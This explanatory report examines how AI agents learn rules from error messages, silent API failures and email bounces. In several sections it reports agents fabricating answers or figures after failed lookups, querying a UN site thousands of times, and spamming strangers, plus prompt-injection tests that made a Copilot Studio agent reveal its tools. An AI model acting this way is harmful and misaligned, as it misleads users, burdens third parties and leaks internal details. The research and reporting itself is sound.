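The paper lists only 343 requests for EvoMaster, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. On a hospital management API, it lists 60 requests for EvoMaster and about 186 for ASTRA. Limiting EvoMaster to ASTRA's number of requests should therefore have had no effect, but when the researchers did this, the share of operations EvoMaster covered fell from 25 percent to zero. The 343 may include only the tests that EvoMaster kept at the end.

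ASTRA had the highest share of operations with a successful reply, or tied for it, on nine of the 11 APIs when the older tools had 30 minutes. When every tool sent the same number of requests, ASTRA came first or tied on all 11. The table shows six of these APIs.

| API | ASTRA | EvoMaster | MOREST | ARAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petstore | 90% | 55% | 15% | 15% |
| Hospital management | 85% | 0% | 35% | 15% |
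| Genome | 100% | 61% | 35% | 57% |
| LanguageTool | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Person | 25% | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Market | 15% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

ASTRA also triggered 33 distinct server errors, which usually indicate a defect in the API. MOREST triggered 29 when it ran for its full 30 minutes and 20 when limited to the number of requests ASTRA made. ASTRA did less well at exercising every branch of an API's code, probably because it concentrates on valid requests and some code runs only when the input is unusual.

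Only some of these results come from reading error messages. The share of rejected requests fell from round to round on only five of the 11 APIs. On four others, including the genome API, every operation succeeded in the first round, so ASTRA had nothing to learn. Its large lead there must come from good initial requests. On the remaining two, the first round produced so many server errors that the later rounds made no difference.

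The test conditions also favored ASTRA. At least ten of the 11 APIs had supplied error messages for the list of categories, so ASTRA encountered few kinds of message that its designers hadn't seen. The researchers left out any API that required a login, depended on outside services or limited the number of requests, and a supplier portal is likely to do all three. ASTRA also had a specification for every API, whereas an outsider using Calder's portal sees only the form.

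*LlamaRestTest* (2025) appeared in the same month as the ASTRA paper and takes a similar approach. The ASTRA paper presents its tool as the first to analyse error messages automatically, and *LlamaRestTest* presents its own as the first to use language models to process an API's replies during testing. LlamaRestTest combines reinforcement learning with small language models that its developers trained to infer dependencies between fields and generate realistic values.

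*APITestGenie* (2026) also describes AutoRestTest, which divides the work among several agents. They use reinforcement learning to learn which operations to call, in what order and with what values, and a language model supplies some of the inputs. ASTRA's advantage is that it writes each rule into a specification, where a person can check it.

### Learning from a verdict or a correction

Testing tools get an answer to each request within seconds, but an agent that handles a company's everyday work may not learn until later whether it did a job properly, and may not learn why. Tablan (2026), in *Learning on the Job, Batteries Included*, reports that an agent's compliance with a business's unwritten rules rose from 20 to 64 percent as it gained experience. The figure comes from a blog post announcing open-source test software and does not appear in the underlying research paper.

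In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested agents that had to serve simulated bank customers. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system in the experiment. The bank's rules were written down, but they were scattered over about 700 documents that the agents could search. A task counted as successful if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. Each agent tried each of 97 tasks four times.

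The agent got its feedback after each conversation, not from error messages. It learned either only whether the outcome was right or, if it had failed, the exact sequence of actions that would have been correct. It then saved a short rule to its memory in the form "when the customer wants this, do that". An agent that knew only that it had failed could record what to avoid, but not what to do instead. The table shows the average success rate over the four attempts.

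| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

The paper's best single-round result came from Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 48 of the 97 tasks in its fourth round with corrections, up from 26 in the first round.

The two kinds of feedback differ most on the hardest tasks. Mistral Large without memory failed all four attempts at 84 of the tasks. It solved five of these at least once with verdicts and 22 with corrections. Most error messages fall between verdicts and corrections. For example, "Carrier reference required" gives the agent much more information than "wrong", but it doesn't provide a complete valid invoice.

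The study found little evidence that agents carry rules from one task to another. When an agent first tried one of the later tasks, its memory already held lessons from most of the others, but it did no better than an agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark's tasks have little in common. The improvement came when an agent repeated a task, even though the simulated customer behaved somewhat differently each time.

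Each model benefited from reading rules the other had written. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, which was more often than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent when it read Mistral Large's rules. So once one supplier's agent has worked out one of Calder's rules, other agents may be able to use it without sending any test invoices.

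Passing on the raw evidence seems to work less well than passing on a finished rule. Geng and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the queries that GPT-4o had chosen, along with the answers. Llama did about as well as with random examples, or slightly better, but consistently worse than when it chose its own queries. The two studies differ in many other ways, but a finished rule may be easier to reuse than the observations that led to it.

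Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the feedback was always correct. A real supplier might wait weeks for a verdict or get a mistaken one from a clerk. The company has released its test software and data, so others can check the results.

### Testing a guess that might be wrong

Several experiments have tested this kind of inference without business software. A model chooses inputs to a black box, sees the outputs and has to state the hidden rule. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* tested 19 models on 96 such boxes of six types. OpenAI's o3 came first on five of the six types and was more than 70 percent accurate on most of the easy boxes, but its average accuracy fell below 40 percent on some of the hard tasks.

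In one puzzle from Geng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o ran a good sequence of tests. The hidden rule allowed strings with some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o tried ABCCCC, and the black box rejected it. From this and other rejections, GPT-4o inferred that every A needed exactly two Cs. It then tested this with ABCC, which the black box accepted.

The researchers also looked at 20 failures of each type in which GPT-4o had only seen ready-made examples. With hidden programs, 17 of the 20 wrong answers were too complicated because the model read more into the examples than they contained. With equations, the model drew a vague conclusion in 16 of the 20 without using the data properly. Letting the model choose its own inputs reduced both kinds of failure, and it usually did better still if it stopped every few queries to analyse what it had seen. On the symbol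 patterns, this raised its score from 24.1 to 34.7 out of 100.

Another weakness is in the choice of tests. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the actual rule, any three numbers in increasing order. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that the guess is too narrow. Only six of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

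In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated this with language models and a variety of number rules. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B found 41 percent of the rules, and only about one in eight of the triples it tested did not fit its own guess. When the researchers told it to pick a property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property, that share rose to about a third, and it found 61 percent of the rules.

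Another technique asked the models to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the two techniques raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent, but according to their detailed results, these averages cover only the six models that reasoned before answering. For the five that answered directly, the instruction to think in opposites raised the average from about 19 to 25 percent, and the two-rule technique lowered it to 13. Better tests evidently don't help much if the model can't draw the right conclusion from them.

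Bertolazzi and colleagues used categories of things instead of numbers. A model might see three vertebrates and have to discover that the rule is "animals", with up to 20 turns to test other triples. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, winning 75 of 100 games, and only 27 percent of its tests were triples it expected to fit the rule. Among the models that did not reason first, that share was between 66 and 82 percent, and the best of them won 41 percent of its games. Even good models sometimes considered the wrong kind of rule. In 92 percent of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter.

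Stronger models have come out since these experiments and probably do better. In most of the games used in the two studies of test choice, the real rule is broader than the first guess, which gives an advantage to tests meant to break the guess. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that in other situations, tests that fit the guess can be just as useful.

An agent that sends invoices, though, normally sends only those it expects the portal to accept, so it will eventually get a refusal if the rule it has inferred is too lax, but never because the rule is too strict. Suppose the gasket maker delivers small orders in its own van for 20 dollars, so these orders have no carrier reference. If its agent had stopped after the second invoice, believing that all freight needs a reference, it would leave the 20 dollars off every such invoice. Calder's portal would accept them all, and the gasket maker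 would lose 20 dollars a delivery without seeing an error message.

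## When agents misread errors and silent failures

If an agent infers a rule that is too strict, following it never causes a refusal. But refusals can mislead an agent too, because one message often has several possible causes. Suppose Calder realises that "Order belongs to another supplier" reveals which order numbers are in use, and replaces it with "Order number not found". An agent that sees the new message can't tell whether the order doesn't exist, the portal is hiding it from this supplier, or the agent mistyped the number.

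Error codes are often just as ambiguous. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Mehan provoked 21 harmless failures on ten servers, for example by requesting a tool that didn't exist. The machine-readable part of the reply signaled a failure in 18 cases but never identified the specific cause. The same code covered five requests for nonexistent tools and three with invalid values. In the other three cases, only the text of the reply revealed an error. The text identified a cause in 19 of the 21 cases, which gives a language model an advantage over a program that reads only codes. The sample is small and includes no rate limits or timeouts, because Mehan avoided overloading any server.

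### How a wrong guess survives

Calder sends the gasket maker a new order, number 20931. A buyer at Calder entered it under a supplier number that the gasket maker stopped using years ago, so the portal hides it from supplier 004471. The agent doesn't know this. It remembers that supplier numbers needed zeros in front, so it guesses that order numbers now need a different format too.

| Invoice | Order number | Agent's guess | Portal's answer |
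|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20931 | The printed number will work | Order number not found |
| 2 | 020931 | Order numbers need six digits | Order number not found |
| 3 | 0020931 | Order numbers need seven digits | Order number not found |
| 4 | 20931-01 | Order numbers need a line number | Order number not found |

An agent can keep believing that the format is the problem after repeated refusals, because each refusal rules out only one format and the agent can always think of another to try.

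The agent had been trying different formats for order 20931. It could expose its mistake by keeping the old five-digit format and entering a different order, 20876, which the portal has recognised before. If the portal returns "Order number not found", the format has probably changed. Any other response, even a refusal because the gasket maker has already billed the full amount, shows that five-digit numbers still work and that the problem is probably with order 20931 itself.

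Jhaveri and colleagues report that in Wason's number experiment, the participants who got the rule right the first time had run almost two tests that contradicted their guess for every one that fit it. The other participants had run about one test that contradicted their guess for every four that fit it.

The agent still can't tell whether order 20931 is missing or hidden, because Calder deliberately gives the same answer in both cases. More invoices won't help, but a phone call to the buyer will.

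### Empty results and SilentProbe

An empty result can be more misleading than an ambiguous error. Suppose the agent searches the portal for orders with the status "unpaid", but Calder's term is "open". The search fails silently because the portal returns an empty list, just as it would for a supplier with no unpaid orders.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in commercial APIs. The researchers searched one service four times for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, changing only how they wrote the two search terms. All four replies reported success.

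| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Left out | 160,884 |

The service recognises "vp" but not "vice_president", so a search for "vice_president" found nobody. The company size range must also be written with a comma. When the researchers used a hyphen, the service ignored the range and returned as many people as if they had left it out. An agent might suspect a problem if the list is empty, but it has little reason to doubt a long list of real people, even if most of them work at companies of the wrong size.

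The researchers turned this comparison into an automatic test. For each field, they sent one request without the field, one with a valid value and one with an altered value, such as a synonym or a number in a different format. If the altered value gave the same results as the valid one, the service had interpreted it correctly. They counted it as a silent failure if the service returned no results, returned the same results as when the field was left out, or interpreted the value as something else.

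One study scored 219 altered requests sent to the live endpoints of 27 vendors. The services interpreted 47 correctly. For the other 172, the outcome depended on how the API's specification expressed the validation rule. Some rules were machine-checkable, meaning a program could enforce them, such as a list of permitted values. Others appeared only in descriptions written for human readers.

| Form of the rule | Honest error | Silent failure |
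|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | 111 | 0 |
| Prose only | 17 | 44 |

The perfect score for machine-checkable rules doesn't show that vendors with such rules handle bad requests better. The researchers reached every vendor through Monid, a single service that offers many vendors' APIs and checks requests against the specification before passing them on. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 honest errors, so those requests never reached a vendor. The experiment does show that a validator can stop a bad request only if the rule is machine-checkable, and that many vendors fail silently when a bad request gets through.

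All four authors disclose ties to Monid. They point out that the results are unflattering to the vendors, not favourable to Monid, but the results are also a good reason to put a validator like Monid's in front of an API. They have released their data, including an identifier for every request, so that others can check individual results.

They also examined 2,501 public API specifications unrelated to Monid. About 40 percent stated at least one rule only in prose, and only 15 percent of all fields had any machine-checkable rule. These figures show how common the conditions for silent failure are, but not how often such failures happen.

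### What agents did with silent failures

Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models ordinary tasks, such as finding engineers at US companies. One field took a department name, and its description gave only one example, "executive". The service accepted at least 17 names, but "engineering" wasn't one of them. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a name that the service didn't accept. With two other fields, whose descriptions listed every permitted value, they failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

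An incomplete description that looks complete can cause a different mistake. A car-search service described its condition field as "used or new", but it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the researchers asked for certified cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. The automatic test can't detect this, because the request is valid and only the user knows it's the wrong one.

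The researchers also let the models see the results, search again and answer the user. Of these 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result caused by a wrong search term. In 12 percent of the 94, the models tried another value, which the researchers counted as detecting the failure, but none of the new values worked. In 41 percent, the models told the user that no such people existed, usually without a caveat. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In 12 percent, they invented a figure.

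The retries failed because the models tried synonyms. One model looked for information security staff under "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's term for the department was "it". Another dropped the department filter, which changed what it was searching for, and got more than 42 million people.

Agents handle a tool's failure much better when the tool reports it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported nonexistent problems in 26.8 percent of trials, so some of those detections may have been luck. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. It never answered dishonestly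 when the tool reported an error, but 45.3 percent of its answers were dishonest, including invented values and false excuses, when the tool reported success but had blacked out the value.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to the moment an agent first accepts bad data, before it retries anything.

### The one-line remedy

Li and colleagues propose adding one line to the specification that lists the permitted values in machine-readable form. When they did this for the department field, silent failures fell from 88 in 88 attempts to zero in 89. The list guides the model's choice and lets a validator reject any other value. Monid's rejections also named the field that was wrong and listed its permitted values, whereas the vendors' own rejections gave only a generic "invalid input" message.

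Calder could do this for order statuses, but not for order numbers without publishing its records.

Agent developers can reduce the damage by changing the prompt. Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers from 14.1 to 0.87 percent by adding one sentence to the model's instructions, which required it to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents that received a warning about a suspicious result still answered wrongly 70.1 percent of the time. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2 percent.

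*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents label each lookup by whether it returned a value, found nothing, failed or returned outdated information. When a lookup finds nothing, the agent may conclude that the record doesn't exist only if the source is complete enough to justify that. Such a label would not have helped with the engineers, though, because the service reported a successful search.

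### A default that sent queries to the wrong place

Even an accurate error message can mislead an agent if the system has silently changed the agent's request. Shanto and Ramanan (2026), in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, built an agent for a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone check the result of a calculation without seeing the underlying data. The system had a separate server for each of three proof types. If a user asked about a job's status and the agent left out the proof type, the status tool silently filled in a default type and queried the server for that type. If the job was on another server, the response was "not found".

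This happened in 267 turns in which the user's job existed. The models stopped after one call in 252 of them, and in 102 they told the user the job didn't exist. The server had reported only that it didn't have the job, and its reply didn't indicate that the tool had chosen the server.

The system's verification tool had no default proof type, so when the agent left the type out, the tool replied that it was required. In four cases, the model then looked up the type, called the tool again and got the right result. Shanto and Ramanan fixed the status tool by having it take the missing type from the stored record of the job, which reduced the number of misdirected queries across the three main models from 198 to zero. They ran each query five times with the models' randomness turned down, so the 267 turns represent far fewer distinct situations.

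Calder could easily make the same mistake. If its portal had a field for the factory that placed the order, and defaulted to the head office when a supplier left it blank, every order from another factory would appear not to exist.

### What confusing answers cost defenders

Confusing answers slow inference. None of the models that retried the department search found an accepted name. But Li and colleagues compiled their list of accepted names by trying many likely terms, so the silent failures hid the names only from senders who gave up early.

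Vague messages also give little protection when the agent can find the mistake in its own request. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. When a request had a missing field or a wrong identifier, the models recovered about as often after "Operation failed." as after a message that explained the cause. However, the models already had the information needed to correct the request, unlike an outsider guessing a hidden code.

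The wording mattered much more when the cause lay outside the request. After a message explaining that they had reached a rate limit, the models completed only 5 percent of the tasks, because they nearly always stopped. After "Operation failed.", they completed 59 percent by sending the request again. The retries worked because the experiment lifted the limit immediately. On a real system with a lasting limit, a vague message would probably just lead to more requests.

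Some agents keep querying even when they recognise that the answers are useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested seven agents with search tools that had stopped returning anything relevant. Even after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. Rowan H-J (2026), in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, concludes that agents very likely run by OpenAI queried a UN trade-statistics site about 16,500 times between April and June 2026, acting as if a filter were blocking them when there was none.

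A false belief can also outlast the task that produced it. If the gasket maker's agent records that new orders need a longer number, it may send the same useless variations next month, and so may other agents that read its notes. Calder would then see several suppliers entering order numbers that don't exist, which looks like enumeration.

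## Email bounces and automatic replies as sources of information

The gasket maker could also email its invoice for order 20931 to Calder. Anyone can write to Calder's accounts address without logging in, so Calder knows less about the sender than it does on the portal. The answers are also less predictable, because a refusal can come from any of several mail servers, from software that reads incoming invoices or from a clerk, and can arrive within a second or after several days.

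### Where a mail server can refuse a message

The agent's mail server first connects to Calder's. The two servers then exchange short commands and numbered replies under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Calder's server can refuse the message at four points:

1. When the other server connects, for example because its network address is on a blocklist of spam sources.
2. When the other server gives the sender's address.
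3. When it gives the recipient's address, for example because Calder has no such mailbox.
4. When it has sent the text and attachments, for example because they are too large or look like spam.

As with Oracle's invoice checks, the order in which a mail server runs its checks can reveal which ones a message passed. If Calder's server refuses a message only after receiving the attachments, it has probably already accepted the recipient's address.

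If the refusal comes during this conversation, the agent's own server still has the message and reports the failure, either immediately or in a bounce. But Calder's server may accept the message and later fail to deliver it, and then it has to send the bounce itself. Twilio, which sends email for businesses, calls this an asynchronous bounce. It may arrive minutes or hours later, so Twilio's records can list the same message as both delivered and bounced.

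A bounce also doesn't always identify the email that failed. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021), a guide for researchers who email large numbers of system operators, warns that someone has to sort these notices by hand and match them to recipients. An agent can sort them itself, but if a notice doesn't identify the email, the agent has to guess which address was wrong.

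### What the status codes reveal

Most bounces include a code of three numbers separated by full stops. *Enhanced Mail System Status Codes* (Vaudreuil, 2003) defined these codes because SMTP had only about 12 useful codes for delivery reports, and each covered several errors. The first number shows whether delivery succeeded (2), failed temporarily (4) or failed permanently (5). The second gives the probable source of the problem, such as the address (1), the mailbox (2) or a security policy (7), and the third gives the precise error. Hansen and Klensin later set up a public registry for new codes.

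| Code | Meaning | What the sender learns about Calder |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | The mailbox does not exist | Nobody at Calder uses this address |
| 5.1.6 | The mailbox has moved and left no forwarding address | The address used to work, so the person may have left |
| 5.2.1 | The mailbox is disabled | The mailbox exists but takes no mail |
| 4.2.2 | The mailbox is full | The mailbox exists, and perhaps nobody reads it |
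| 5.7.1 | The sender may not write to this address | A filter blocked the sender, and the mailbox may or may not exist |
| 5.7.2 | The sender may not write to this mailing list | The address belongs to a list, not a person |

Another code, 5.1.3, means that the address is badly formed, a mistake the sender could have found without contacting Calder. The codes in the table, however, depend on Calder's records or settings. Code 5.1.6 helps a supplier whose usual contact has left, but it also helps a stranger compiling a list of Calder's current staff.

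Vaudreuil acknowledged that such precise codes might disclose more about an organisation's internal mail system. The standard therefore includes a generic code, X.7.0, which a server can use when its security policy forbids a fuller explanation.

Agents can turn address errors into rules for later tasks. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent tried to email two people by entering their names where the tool required addresses, and got the error "Invalid email address". It looked up the addresses and sent the emails, but the task still counted as a failure. The agent then wrote itself a guideline to look up each name first, ask the user if it finds no match, and correct only the recipients that failed after an error. The guideline also tells it to check that each address contains an @ and a domain, but an invented address would pass that check.

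### Why bounces are unreliable evidence

Some mail servers accept every address, even if the mailbox doesn't exist. *Dead Letters to Alice* (2016) investigated whether the email addresses that people had published with their encryption keys still worked. The researchers first tested each server with a long random name that almost certainly had no mailbox. The FBI's server refused it, while the CIA's accepted it. If a server accepted the random name, the researchers marked all its addresses as inconclusive, because acceptance didn't show that a mailbox existed. They suggest that an organisation might accept all addresses to hide which accounts exist, or to receive mail with mistyped addresses.

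*Email Deliverability Benchmarks 2026* (Lebda, 2026) reports that 33.1 percent of 10.2 million address checks by Lebda's company, BounceZero, reached domains that accept every address. Another 12.3 percent of the addresses were invalid, nearly all of them on domains with working mail servers. People mostly check addresses they doubt, so a smaller share of ordinary email probably goes to invalid addresses.

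A refusal can also be temporary. Some servers use greylisting, which means they deliberately reject the first message from an unfamiliar sender and accept it when the sending server tries again, because many spammers don't retry. *Not that Simple*, a study of email providers, found that greylisting cut spam by about half without affecting regular mail. Hager and Petrlic studied other temporary refusals, in which servers rejected emails seemingly at random even though they had passed every authentication check, and found that the authentication mechanisms weren't the cause. A temporary refusal can eventually become final. Slides from M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, classify a message that has expired after several attempts as a hard bounce, the same category as a message to a nonexistent user.

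Even a specific code can have several causes. *Undeliverable* (2024), a real bounce from Microsoft's Office 365, reports error 5.1.1, which should mean that the mailbox doesn't exist, but it also lists a faulty forwarding rule and incorrect mail settings as possible causes. Twilio's *bounce and block classifications* notes that providers change their codes and wording over time, so a rule that an agent recorded earlier may no longer apply.

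Some messages bounce because of a problem on the sender's side. One notice headed *Mail delivery failed* (2024) lists a permanent error for the address of a mailing list run by RIPE, a European community of network operators. The old three-digit code is 550, which M3AAWG's slides define as a nonexistent address. But the newer code is 5.7.1, and the reason given is "Generating too many errors with receivers". The refusal apparently came from a relay handling the sender's outgoing mail. Another notice with the same heading, *Mail delivery failed* (2024), lists an Alaskan mailing list as the failed address, but delivery failed because the sender's domain had used up its allowance of 300 delivery failures per hour. In both cases, an agent that read only the address and the words "permanent error" would delete a working contact.

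Refusals because of spam filters reveal more about the filter than about the recipient. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) analysed spam that passed through home internet connections. Of the messages that spammers managed to send in full, receiving servers rejected 76 percent. The researchers could sort these by cause because the servers' error messages gave it away:

- The content triggered a spam filter in 69.49 percent of cases.
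- The connection's network address was on a blocklist in 30.19 percent.
- The message failed an authentication check in 0.31 percent.

The spammers could read the same messages and learn which defence had stopped them.

### What the AI Village agents learned from bounces

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives language-model agents their own computers and email accounts and sets them open-ended goals. In late 2025, agents running on four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. They wrote to charities about a tool that checks eligibility for benefits, and to games journalists about a word puzzle. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the agents invented most of the addresses and that only a few dozen emails reached a person.

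The agents noticed that emails were bouncing. The project's publisher, AI Digest, posts a summary of each goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these summaries, and they may contain errors. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) mentions three bounces on the first day of emailing and several more by the next day. The agents responded mainly by sending follow-ups and writing to more than 20 other organisations.

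The agents made more use of bounces when promoting the puzzle. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, 6 of 29 emails to technology and gaming addresses bounced, compared with none of 60 to healthcare organisations. The agents paused to check their contacts and drew up an "Email Reliability Matrix", which rated addresses that begin with a specific role, such as "wellness" or "tips", as more reliable than general ones such as "contact" or "hello".

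The difference was almost certainly not due to chance. If the six bounces had been spread at random among the 89 emails, all six would have been in the technology and gaming group only about once in 1,200 times. But the two groups differed in both the kind of organisation and the kind of address, so the agents couldn't tell which difference explained the bounces.

They also counted every email that didn't bounce as delivered, but the healthcare organisations' servers may have accepted every address. Sixty deliveries to healthcare organisations alone would be hard to reconcile with Tekofsky's estimate that a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone. By the final count, the puzzle had 25 visitors, about half of whom came from an email, which also suggests that few people read the emails.

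The agents sent hundreds more emails that December, this time to thank programmers and teachers. One agent had learned to find real addresses in public code repositories. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes how the agents verified each email by looking for Gmail's confirmation message and checking the "Sent" folder, which showed only that Gmail had accepted the message. The programmer Dan Abramov then told them that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop."

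The agents could not have learned this from a bounce, because the emails had arrived. The project's co-creator, Adam Binksmith, instructed them not to send any more unsolicited email. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a reply in which Binksmith acknowledged that he probably should have given that instruction during the poverty project.

### Inboxes that feed business processes

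A bounce mostly gives information about the address. When a message gets through, software at many organisations reads it and replies automatically, especially at addresses for invoices, support requests or insurance claims. The reply can reveal what the process requires and what the organisation's records contain.

Suppose Calder has an inbox like this for invoices. The gasket maker's agent emails its invoice for order 20931, the order the portal couldn't find.

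| Time | What the agent sends | Calder's automatic reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The invoice as a Word file | Please send invoices as PDF or XML files |
| 10:00 | The same invoice as a PDF | Case 58112: delivery note number missing |
| 14:00 | A new PDF with the delivery note number | Case 58152: order 20931 is under supplier 002163. Supplier Records will contact you within five working days |

The first two replies reveal only rules that Calder could publish, the accepted file types and a required field.

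The third reply shows that the missing order is under the gasket maker's old supplier number. Calder had changed its portal to hide this kind of information, but that works only if its other systems hide it too, and nobody had changed the inbox. The reply does no harm here, because both numbers belong to the gasket maker. But if the agent had mistyped the order number, the same kind of reply could have revealed which other supplier had that order.

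The case numbers can also reveal how quickly Calder opens cases. If Calder numbers all its cases in one series, it opened 39 others between the agent's second and third emails, or about ten an hour. The name of the responsible team helps a supplier that wants to phone, but it also helps a fraudster impersonate that team convincingly by email.

Email is slower than a form, so a sender usually gets fewer answers, but each answer can contain more information. Calder's third reply alone showed that an order existed, which supplier it was under, who would handle the problem and how long that would take.

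### When an AI agent answers the inbox

Calder's software chooses from replies that somebody wrote in advance. If a language model writes the replies instead, it can disclose information that nobody intended to put in an email.

*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the security company Zenity tested this. Microsoft had published a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming. Zenity built a simplified copy that read every email sent to a support inbox, looked up the customer's records and forwarded the request to the right employee.

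The researchers then sent the inbox an email written to look like new instructions for the agent, a technique called prompt injection. The agent replied with the names of the documents it used as sources. After a second email, it listed its tools and what each one did, including a tool for retrieving customer records and an internal search tool that is part of Copilot Studio. An outsider could use such a list to work out which data the agent can reach and what else it might be able to do. The researchers tested only their copy, so McKinsey's own agent might have replied differently.

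An agent may also disclose such details because it is trying to help. In a transcript in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone complained to an agent that their emails weren't getting through. The agent replied with the names of its main and backup email tools and said its automatic mail checker had last run more than ten hours earlier.

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in 2026 that invited strangers to email an AI agent and extract the contents of a file of secrets. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with about 15 lines of security instructions. In three days it received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders and didn't reveal the secret to any of them. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without success.

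Those attempts weren't all independent and equally good. If they had been, the result would put each one's chance of success below about 1 in 2,000, with 95 percent confidence. Most people sent a single email instead of trying a conversation. The agent also started skipping emails after a few hundred attacks because it assumed they were all alike, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around email 500, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise, which may have made it more cautious than in everyday work. Willison concludes that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail too.

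Irarrázaval would have preferred the agent to answer every email, as a harder test. "Each reply is information," he writes, and a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. For example, when someone emailed to congratulate the agent on the challenge's success on Hacker News, it replied that this could be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. The reply didn't disclose the secret, but it showed what the agent treated as suspicious, which a patient sender could use in the next email.

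Irarrázaval's instructions also named the one file the agent had to protect. Few companies would think to list the names of an agent's tools or the existence of a particular order as secrets.

### Defences and their costs

Calder has to decide how its mail server should handle email to a nonexistent address. If the server refuses the email as soon as it receives the recipient's address, an honest sender learns about a typo almost at once. Early refusal also prevents backscatter, which is bounces sent to people whose addresses a spammer forged as the sender. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) warns that a server which accepts mail and bounces it later can end up on blocklists for sending backscatter. But early refusal lets anyone test which addresses exist, just as some websites let anyone test which usernames exist.

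Calder could hide which addresses exist by accepting mail sent to any address at its domain. Someone would then have to search the misaddressed mail, most of it spam, for messages like one from a supplier who typed "acounts" instead of "accounts". If the server avoided that work by sending bounces later, the bounces would reveal the same information as an early refusal and also cause backscatter.

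A compromise is to refuse unknown recipients but limit how many a sender may try. This stops someone with a list of thousands of guesses, though not someone with two good ones. The limit can also hurt honest senders who share a mail server with a dishonest one. Something similar happened to AgentMail's *Outbound email disruption on August 19, 2026* (2026)

An incident report explains why customers of AgentMail, which provides inboxes for AI agents, lost service. After a few accounts sent unsolicited email, Amazon Web Services, which carries AgentMail's messages, stopped all of AgentMail's outgoing mail for about eight hours. AgentMail now limits how many different people a new account can contact. It also suspends accounts whose bounces reach a threshold, so an agent that guesses addresses can lose its mailbox.

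For the invoice inbox, Calder could send everyone the same acknowledgement, such as "We have received your email and will reply within five working days." This would reveal nothing about its orders, but the gasket maker would have waited up to a week to find out that Calder doesn't accept Word files. A fixed acknowledgement also may not make an agent wait. Some of the charities that AI Village contacted sent automatic replies promising an answer in five business days, and the agents still sent urgent follow-ups saying "TODAY ONLY". Automatic acknowledgements can also cause backscatter, since some go to forged addresses.

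Calder could send detailed replies only to registered suppliers. It can't rely on the sender's address alone, because anyone can forge one. Mail servers can check published records and digital signatures to see whether a message came from the domain it names, but *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* notes that even large universities can fail to set these up. A small gasket maker may well not have set them up either.

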